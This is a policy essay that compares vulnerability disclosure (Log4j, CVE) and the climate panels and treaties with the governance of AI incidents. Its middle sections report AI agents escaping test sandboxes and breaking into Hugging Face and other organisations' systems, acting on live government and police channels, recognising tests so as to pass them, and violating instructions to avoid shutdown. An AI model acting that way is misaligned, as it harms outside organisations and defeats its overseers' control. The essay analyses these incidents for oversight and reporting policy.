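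Before a flaw enters the public catalogue, its finder normally tells the software's maker in private. The maker prepares a patch (a correction that users install), and then both publish the flaw. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the period of secrecy is called an embargo. The finder can press a slow company by threatening to publish anyway. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in its own and other companies' software, usually allows 90 days for a patch.

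One of the most serious tests of this system came from Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of products. A feature added in 2013 let attackers run their own commands on a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written message. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a US panel of officials and company experts, gives the sequence:

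| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emails Apache a description and demonstration of the flaw |
| 29 November | Apache's volunteers begin reviewing a fix on a public website |
| 6 December | They prepare a trial version |
| 9 December | The engineer warns Apache that people are discussing the flaw on WeChat, and reports of attacks appear on Twitter |
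| 10 December | Apache releases the patch early and publishes the flaw's CVE number; CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urges users to install the patch |
| 17 December | CISA gives civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw |
| 28 December | Researchers' tally of further flaws in Log4j reaches four |

Apache had a patch ready 16 days after the first email, but the flaw did not stay secret. Apache had judged a full embargo impractical because so many organisations used Log4j. The board thought it reasonable to suspect that the Chinese security company behind the WeChat post had learned of the flaw from the trial version, but couldn't confirm this.

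Installing the patch took far longer than writing it, because nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, and the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. Cooperation may be part of the reason, but this is hard to test because the board found no authoritative data on how often attackers had used the flaw.

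### Why competitors take part, and what could stop them

Companies share warnings mainly because they run much of the same code. A flaw in Log4j endangered Alibaba's competitors as much as Alibaba, and a company that stays out of these exchanges may learn of a flaw only when attackers exploit it. During the Log4j emergency, members of a group run by CISA shared 17 analyses with the agency days before publishing them.

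Researchers want public credit for their discoveries, and companies don't want a reputation for ignoring warnings. A company that ignored one will have a weaker defence if customers sue. Testing someone else's system can look like hacking, so many companies promise not to sue researchers who follow their disclosure rules. The strongest temptation not to report a flaw comes from spy agencies and criminals, who will pay for unreported flaws.

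The system depends on a few poorly protected parts. Volunteers with little money maintain software that large companies use for free, and one government pays for the common catalogue, CVE. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its US contract to run CVE would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. By then some members of CVE's board had announced a foundation to take over the catalogue, and the EU opened its own database in May. ICANN faces less of this risk because fees on domain names fund its work. The board that reviewed Log4j ended in January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed its members.

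### When the law requires a report

Governments have increasingly made reporting compulsory. Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. According to the Chinese government, Alibaba told the ministry about the Log4j flaw on 13 December, nearly three weeks after it told Apache. The Star's *Alibaba admits it was slow to report software bug after Beijing rebuke* (2021) reports that the ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company, which said it had not realised how serious the flaw was. The Cyber Safety Review Board feared that such rules could give a government early access to unpatched flaws and deter researchers from warning those who could fix them.

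The EU's Cyber Resilience Act reduces this danger by requiring reports only on flaws that attackers are already using and on severe incidents that affect a product's security. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on a severe incident within a month of the fuller notification. Manufacturers send these reports to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team, so the kind of team that Carnegie Mellon pioneered as a voluntary service now has a role in regulation.

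A legal duty to report also needs to define clearly which incidents it covers. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years later officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

### The AI incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. They had got out of a closed environment during an internal test of their cybersecurity skills. The models had used a previously unknown software flaw, which OpenAI reported to the software's maker. OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office.

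The announcement prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July. It found three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. It notified its testing partner and the organisations it could reach on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and might never have learned of them without OpenAI's disclosure.

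More disclosures followed. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests of an Anthropic model, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar case that summer. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

Other warnings came late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a public health statistics site, and then emailed a general inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when a newspaper asked. In a case involving a German wiki, outside researchers discovered what OpenAI's agents had done. OpenAI then filed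 a report with the EU, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Outsiders could check these accounts only as far as the companies let them. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face case. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI restricted them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The site also reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Anthropic promised METR wider access, including staff interviews and records from outside the period of the incidents.

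### What AI developers must report

The United States had no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model that had not yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. State and EU rules set these deadlines:

| Jurisdiction | What developers must report | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
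| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |

Signatories to the EU code must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the short deadlines. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the three state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may not know whether the risk is higher until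 someone has investigated, and one of the main purposes of a report is to start an investigation.

California officials concluded that the Hugging Face case fell outside the law, and one said at a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

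Lawyers disagree about the EU's rules too. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the Hugging Face case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future cases may not be. The duty to report also begins only when a model goes on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was never released, so the rules may not cover the models that companies test first and understand least.

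The federal government began to set up AI incident reporting in October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It put an official in charge of designing a reporting process, but no federal statute clearly requires companies to use one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published the same month. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. The guidance also opens a channel for reporting near misses.

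This definition would cover much more than California's, but a deadline that starts at discovery would not speed up detection. In another case that Hoefer describes, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the time between Anthropic noticing and the police hearing.

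### Channels between companies

Several leading developers agreed in 2025 to privately exchange warnings about flaws and threats. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch by early 2027 a standards body without government oversight.

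None of this yet amounts to an AI equivalent of FIRST, with vetted contacts in many countries. The planned incident channel between the United States and China connects governments, and signatories of the 2026 Paris Call only recognised the value of sharing alerts. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that the EU does not require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. A response team would be the easiest part of the cyber system to copy. A known contact at OpenAI and a promise to call within a day require no new science, and would have served Australia's government better.

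### Can anyone patch a tendency?

The rest of the cyber system is harder to apply to AI, because a harmful tendency in a model differs from a flaw in a program. Apache could run the Alibaba engineer's demonstration and see Log4j fail. A model may behave differently each time it faces the same situation, so reproducing a tendency means estimating how often it occurs. A model that takes a harmful action in one run out of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all of 100 tests, but would take that action about 1,000 times in a million runs.

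Anthropic partly reproduced the behaviour behind its most worrying incident. In simulations of the same situation, newer models still acted harmfully, but less often than the model involved. Anthropic was cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. Outside researchers would find it harder to repeat such experiments, especially on an unreleased model.

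Cataloguing works much better for incidents than for tendencies. The AI Incident Database collects press reports on the Hugging Face case, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the harm. Both record what happened, whereas a CVE entry identifies a defect in particular versions of a product so that users can check whether they have it. A tendency such as "recklessness" has no comparable boundary and may appear to different degrees in many models. A more useful catalogue might list standard tests and how often each version of a model fails them, although developers could then train their models to pass those tests without removing the underlying tendency.

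Patching is the weakest part of the comparison. Apache's programmers could find the faulty feature and restrict it. Anthropic looked for the cause of its model's biased reasoning, a habit of reading evidence in ways that justified continuing the task, but found no single one. Further training seems to have reduced the habit, but nobody can point to a corrected line of code to show that it has gone. Distributing a fix is easier than it was for Log4j when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can replace the model for every customer at once. It cannot replace copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

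In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Satya Thallam (2026) argues that the incidents resulted from faulty test environments that existing cybersecurity standards would have prevented, rather than from models outsmarting people. If this is right, ordinary security practice covers most of the problem. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and at first described them as closer to operational failures. It changed its emphasis in September, after experiments in which stronger hints that the targets were real did not meaningfully change one model's behaviour. Companies can fix the test environment like any other software, but the model would keep the same tendency when used somewhere less secure.

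### Confidentiality and competition law

An embargo on a software flaw keeps attackers from using it before a patch exists. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, but much less to a model that misbehaves without anyone trying to make it. Developers could often warn one another about that kind of tendency immediately.

Companies may also stay silent because a candid report can expose trade secrets, embarrass a victim or, as Hoefer notes, help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. California keeps incident reports out of its public-records system, and the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing reports on. This encourages candour with the state but can prevent other developers from learning from incidents. The European Commission says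 that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. GovAI goes further and proposes trials of safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and honestly.

Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle to warnings than companies sometimes suggest. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. Companies can leave prices, customers and launch dates out of a warning that an AI model escaped from a test.

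An agreement to delay new models differs from an exchange of incident reports because it restricts what competitors sell. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat such an agreement as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would therefore face less legal risk in exchanging incident reports and test methods than in deciding when its members may release models.

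## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the scientific panels on AI

Incident reports each describe one event, but governments also need an assessment of the evidence as a whole. The IPCC, which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988, provides this for climate change. It assesses published studies, and an IPCC factsheet describes the results as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. For example, the IPCC can estimate how much warming a given cut in emissions would prevent, but it doesn't tell governments to make the cut.

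Two AI initiatives now perform the IPCC's basic task but follow very little of its procedure. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, and the UN's scientific panel on AI began work in 2026.

### How the climate panel writes its reports

The IPCC's members are 195 governments, which commission each report and agree its outline. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees. Authors are volunteers whose usual employers keep paying them. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to adapt to them, and mitigation (ways to limit emissions).

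Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Authors must address every comment (IPCC, 2024), and the IPCC later publishes their written replies. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 papers and addressed about 78,000 comments.

Governments then meet to endorse the report, in what another IPCC factsheet (2024) describes as a dialogue between the report's users and its writers. They accept the full report as a whole, but approve its summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The summary is the part that ministers and journalists are most likely to read. Authors attend the meeting and decide whether proposed amendments are scientifically correct, as Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy* explains. A government can therefore keep an accurate sentence out of the summary, but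 the authors' check should prevent it from adding a false one.

A full cycle of reports takes six to seven years.

### What approval does to the text

Summaries usually get longer during government review and approval, by 17 to 53 per cent in recent reports. Delegates probably find it easier to settle an objection by adding a qualification than by persuading another country to drop a sentence it wants to keep.

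Summaries can also lose material when a subject is too divisive. In Berlin in 2014, delegates couldn't agree on graphs showing emissions by country income group, so the summary on mitigation omitted them, though the full report kept the data. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* gives a later example, based on notes from the only media outlet allowed into the room. Finland wanted a summary to state that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear. The published summary still warned that, without further measures, existing fossil fuel infrastructure would emit more carbon dioxide than limiting warming to 1.5 degrees allows.

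In return for this influence, governments find it harder to dispute the science later, because their own delegates approved every sentence of the summary. This doesn't always work. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5 degrees of warming, but two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report.

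### Whether the findings moved policy

People in government do use the summaries. *The Politics of Approval*, a chapter on the final stage of the process, describes how sentences and figures from the summaries reach ministers' speeches, news coverage and campaign groups' reports, and shape negotiations through them. It is much harder to show that the summaries led a government to adopt a policy it would otherwise have rejected.

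Britain is one of the clearest cases. A week after the IPCC published its report on 1.5 degrees of warming, the British government asked its official climate advisers whether to tighten the country's target for 2050. In May 2019 they recommended net zero emissions by that year, and Parliament made the target law in June. Unlike most countries, Britain already had a climate law and an official body to turn the IPCC's findings into a national target.

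Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report. Emissions might have risen faster without the IPCC, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The panel can reduce doubt about the danger, which matters if doubt is what keeps governments from acting. Even without that doubt, a country would still have an incentive to let others make the cuts.

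### The dispute over the next report

Governments also control the IPCC's timetable and budget, and by late 2026 they had failed at six meetings in a row to agree when to publish the main parts of its seventh assessment. Some governments want all three working groups to finish in time for the second global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement that ends in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation after the stocktake.

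Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. Two of them would complete all three reports by September or October 2028. Another would delay the mitigation report until February 2029, and the slowest would delay both the impacts and mitigation reports until that year. Only the physical science report would be ready under any of the four by June 2028, when the stocktake's technical phase ends. The faster timetables would therefore get the other two reports to ministers in time for the final summit, but too late for the experts' review.

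Opponents of a faster schedule argue that it would give authors, whom the IPCC selected only in August 2025, less than three years, and that a political deadline would politicise the science. Countries with few climate scientists also need time to review long drafts. An envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that it was a "travesty" for a handful of countries to delay science that the envoy's people needed to save lives. Oil exporters such as Russia and Saudi Arabia may also prefer a stocktake with less new evidence on cutting emissions, though this explains Kenya's position less well.

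The quarrel then spread to money, because some governments objected to budgets that seemed to favour a particular timetable. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the IPCC's secretariat could not have used even its existing money for meetings and everyday work. Governments settled on a partial budget at an online session that ended on 4 December 2026. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session reports that the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part online, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said earlier that publishing everything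 by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

The United States has largely left the IPCC process. The Trump administration kept American officials away from an IPCC meeting in February 2025, and in January 2026 the president ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The panel lost one of its traditional main donors as a result. A large country loses fairly little by leaving. The United States gave up its say over the summaries, but it can still read the reports, and American scientists can still write them because observer organisations may nominate authors.

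### The International AI Safety Report

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the countries at Bletchley agreed to commission a report on the state of AI science. The British government took charge of it, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, chaired it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before the summit in New Delhi.

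More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report notes that the secretariat sits in Britain's AI Security Institute. This arrangement has let the report appear quickly, but it makes the report dependent on one government's continued interest.

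The report focuses on general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to reduce them, and makes no specific policy recommendations. Its team also publishes shorter updates between editions. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes one of these, which found that the number of AI companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled in 2025, but that it was uncertain how well these frameworks worked in practice.

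### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader remit and a closer tie to governments as a whole. General Assembly Resolution 79/325 created it on 26 August 2025, together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its 40 members come from every region and include two from the United States and two from China. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's remit excludes military AI.

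Members first met in March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. In this report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reached these main findings:

- **Capabilities and safeguards:** AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months.
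- **Control:** Nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.
- **Concentration:** Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15 per cent.
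- **Benefits:** AI has helped with drug design, cancer detection and eye screening, but gains depend on local skills, institutions and follow-up care.
- **Harms:** These include sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and girls, and chatbots that reinforce users' delusions or suicidal thoughts.

Members also identified an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. The panel was fairly frank about what it didn't know. On jobs, for example, it cited both an American study that found a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations and Danish data that showed almost no effect.

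The two AI bodies agree on much, but Bengio leads both, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its central points, including the evidence dilemma. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if two separate teams had reached the same conclusions from different studies.

### How independent the panels are

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
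|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role at the start | Commission reports, agree outlines, nominate authors | Commissioned the report; nominate advisers | Set the mandate and appoint members |
| Who settles the wording | Governments and authors for the summary; authors for the full report | Authors | Members |
| Usual interval | Six to seven years | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with briefs on particular subjects |

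When states negotiated the UN panel, they disagreed about how independent it should be from governments. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries on AI at the UN, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence it.

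Both sides had a reasonable case. A panel that governments help to run is more likely to study what they need to know, and most developing countries have few AI researchers of their own to do this. The IPCC's experience supports the richer countries' caution, since requiring consensus gives each government a stake in the findings but also lets a few governments delay the timetable. Companies might develop several new models while an AI panel with the same rules was still negotiating its schedule.

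Governments settled the argument by adopting a vague resolution. Oweke points out that the resolution doesn't explain how the AI panel should set its rules of procedure, whereas a plenary of all members sets the IPCC's. The omission gives the AI panel more freedom, but governments that dislike a finding can say they never agreed to the method behind it.

The lack of line-by-line approval has already affected the content. The preliminary report states that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it calls a UN platform for talks between governments, developers and scientists "one promising option". Delegates at an IPCC session would probably have disputed both statements, because they come close to recommending policy. Some governments may also see the second statement as a UN body recommending a larger role for the UN.

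Governments had tried to limit the UN's influence. Oweke reports that they didn't want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. As a safeguard, the people who help edit and draft reports answer to the panel on matters of substance. The panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and Omidyar Network, a philanthropic fund, for contributions that it could not have worked without. With so few donors, the panel is vulnerable if one of them loses interest.

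Developing and richer countries agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. The United Nations describes all members as independent of any government, company or institution, and they have promised not to take instructions from anyone. That promise covers direct orders but not subtler pressure, such as a researcher's reluctance to embarrass an employer. Oweke notes that some of the companies have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

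Four technology company employees can't control a panel of 40, and excluding them would deprive it of useful knowledge. The IPCC has also had authors from oil companies. A sensible compromise would be to publish each member's financial interests, including shares, and to keep company employees from leading the chapters on safety. The greater difficulty is that all 40 members depend on companies for evidence.

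### When companies hold the evidence

Climate scientists can study the climate without an oil company's permission. Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and scientists elsewhere could check his results with their own instruments. Exxon's scientists projected global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, but the company later cast doubt on it in public, which may have delayed action. University researchers reached the same conclusions as Exxon's scientists without access to the company's files.

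Outsiders can query an AI model that is on sale and can study an open one in detail, but they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, for example, was never on sale. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and that government experts mostly receive the results developers choose to share. The panel's own report also relies on information from developers, citing leading developers' policies to support its statement that they have begun to hold back models that exceed internal risk limits.

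Some models can recognise a test, so running more tests on finished models wouldn't be enough. Suppose officials estimate a one in ten chance that a new model would behave dangerously in real use but well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, it will pass whether or not it is dangerous, so a pass leaves the chance at one in ten. Now suppose testers can also look inside the model with a detector that flags 80 per cent of such dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. If the detector doesn't flag the model, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a detector works this well on the strongest models. Outsiders can't check this without access to the models' internal workings.

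Different kinds of access would answer different questions:

| What outsiders can examine | What they could learn | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a released model | Its visible abilities and behaviour | Behaviour it shows only outside tests |
| Its internal workings | Possible signs of deception or hidden abilities | How its developer trained and tested it |
| Training and test records | Whether the developer left out unfavourable results | Problems that appear only in use |
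| Anonymised usage data and incident records | How people use the model and what goes wrong | Risks from models not yet in use |
| Unreleased models | Dangers before the public faces them | Projects the company doesn't disclose |

The UN panel can't demand access to the internal workings of companies' models or to their test records, since its mandate is to assess existing research. A developer that refuses to cooperate with the panel currently faces almost no consequences. Regulators and national testing bodies would have to obtain the access and publish enough for the panel to use. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests companies' models, and governments could give such bodies a legal right to this access so that they don't have to rely on invitations.

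Secrecy is a further problem, even for testers with good access. Anyone can look up the studies behind an IPCC finding, but a company may reasonably refuse to publish its model's internal workings or instructions for a cyberattack, so readers would have to trust the testers. It would help if a second team repeated the most important tests under the same confidentiality rules, and if the testers published their methods, the number of tests and all the non-sensitive results. This would be less open than climate science, but much better than a company's summary of its own results.

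### Can annual reports keep up?

A cycle of six to seven years would be too slow to be useful for much of AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than 2,000-fold in six and a half years. Few people would trust a projection that far ahead, but at this pace much would change even within a year. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, the UN panel plans its next annual report for May 2027, ten months after the first. In those ten months, task length would grow roughly threefold on the same trend, or nearly sixfold at the faster rate of a doubling every four months.

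Some numbers in the July report are already out of date. The panel reported a top score of 45 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2 per cent. Claude used tools such as web search, which may explain part of the difference. The panel itself described results on AI's ability to do AI research as a minimum, because models had improved since the tests.

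Publishing more often would help only partly. Researchers need time to run a study and write it up before a panel can assess it, so even a monthly report would describe models from some months earlier. The UN panel can issue briefs on urgent subjects between its annual reports, but Oweke notes that these undergo less scientific scrutiny. An early brief that exaggerated a danger could make governments slower to believe the next brief.

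Annual reports are better suited to findings that change slowly. A new model can make a test score outdated within weeks, but a few companies will still control the technology, and outsiders will still be unable to check most of their safety claims. For fast-moving risks, governments need warnings within days, in the form of test results and incident reports. The panel could assess each year whether those warnings had been accurate and whether anyone had acted on them.

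## The climate treaties from Kyoto to Paris

The IPCC assesses climate science, but governments negotiate their response to climate change under a separate set of treaties. They adopted the first, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 1992, and nearly every country joined, including the United States. Its aim is to keep greenhouse gases below the level at which they would dangerously disrupt the climate. Governments did not agree on what that level was, and they set no binding limits. They promised to count and report their emissions and to keep negotiating at annual meetings called Conferences of the Parties (COPs).

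Rich countries had produced most of the emissions up to then, so they agreed to act first. This seemed fair in 1992, but it caused trouble as emissions from developing countries grew.

### Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set binding emissions targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community. Together, the targets would cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty, and could not sell emissions credits until it was on course to meet its targets again.

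In principle, this kind of penalty can solve a prisoner's dilemma, but it never applied to the largest emitters. Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries without limiting developing ones. President Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. China, which had no target under the protocol, overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006.

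Canada accepted a target, missed it by a wide margin and announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol, before anyone could apply the penalty. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for its second period, from 2013 to 2020. Governments ratified the amendment for that period so slowly that it took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

The 36 countries that took part throughout Kyoto's first period all complied, nine of them by using credits from elsewhere. But much of the fall in their emissions came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry in the early 1990s, before the protocol existed. Any country could avoid Kyoto's penalty by leaving, so the penalty could work only on countries that wanted to stay.

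### How pledge and review works

Governments tried to negotiate a successor to Kyoto in Copenhagen in 2009 and failed. A smaller group of leaders instead wrote a short accord that invited each country to list a target it had chosen itself. In Paris in 2015, governments built a treaty, the Paris Agreement, on this idea, which is known as pledge and review. Each party sets its own target, and others examine its progress but cannot punish it. The agreement's shared goal is to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

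The agreement runs in a five-year cycle:

1. Each country submits a national target, which should go further than its previous one.
2. Every two years, it reports its emissions and its progress in a common format, and outside experts review the report.
3. A global stocktake compares what all countries have done together with the shared goal.
4. Countries take the result into account when they prepare their next targets.

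Governments completed the first stocktake in Dubai in December 2023, and targets for 2035 were due in February 2025.

The clearest legal duties in the Paris Agreement are procedural. A country must submit a target and report on it, but missing the target does not in itself break the agreement. The International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that countries must also make a genuine effort to meet their targets, an opinion that might help people who sue their governments. The agreement's compliance committee can only ask questions and offer help.

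Governments have not taken even the procedural duties very seriously. In *UNEP*, an article on the UN Environment Programme's yearly assessment of climate pledges, Tandon and Keating (2025) report that 95 per cent of countries missed the February deadline. No member of the G20 group of large economies had strengthened its 2030 target. By October 2026 about a third of countries had still not submitted new targets, and they faced no penalty.

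When countries choose their own targets, they can also easily look good by promising little. UNEP expected Turkey and Russia to cut emissions faster than they had pledged, and Britain and Canada to fall short, but that doesn't mean Russia has the better climate policy. A reviewer has to judge both whether a country met its target and whether the target was demanding, and governments at the COPs have found the second question much harder to discuss.

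### What changed after Paris

UNEP estimated in 2025 that the policies in force when governments adopted the Paris Agreement would have led to warming of just below 4 degrees this century. Its October 2026 report projects 2.8 degrees under current policies and 2.6 degrees if countries fully meet their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, gives almost the same figures.

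| Estimate | Warming under policies in force | Warming if countries meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, looking back at 2015 | Just below 4°C | Not given |
| UNEP, November 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, October 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

Small differences between these numbers mean little. Borenstein's (2026) *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal 'in the next few years'* cites another UN report, published seven weeks before UNEP's, that put warming under current policies at 2.6 degrees. The starting point is uncertain too. Greenpeace describes a fall from 3–3.5 degrees, which probably reflects the pledges countries made shortly before Paris. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reports that scientists in 2015 thought warming could reach 5 degrees.

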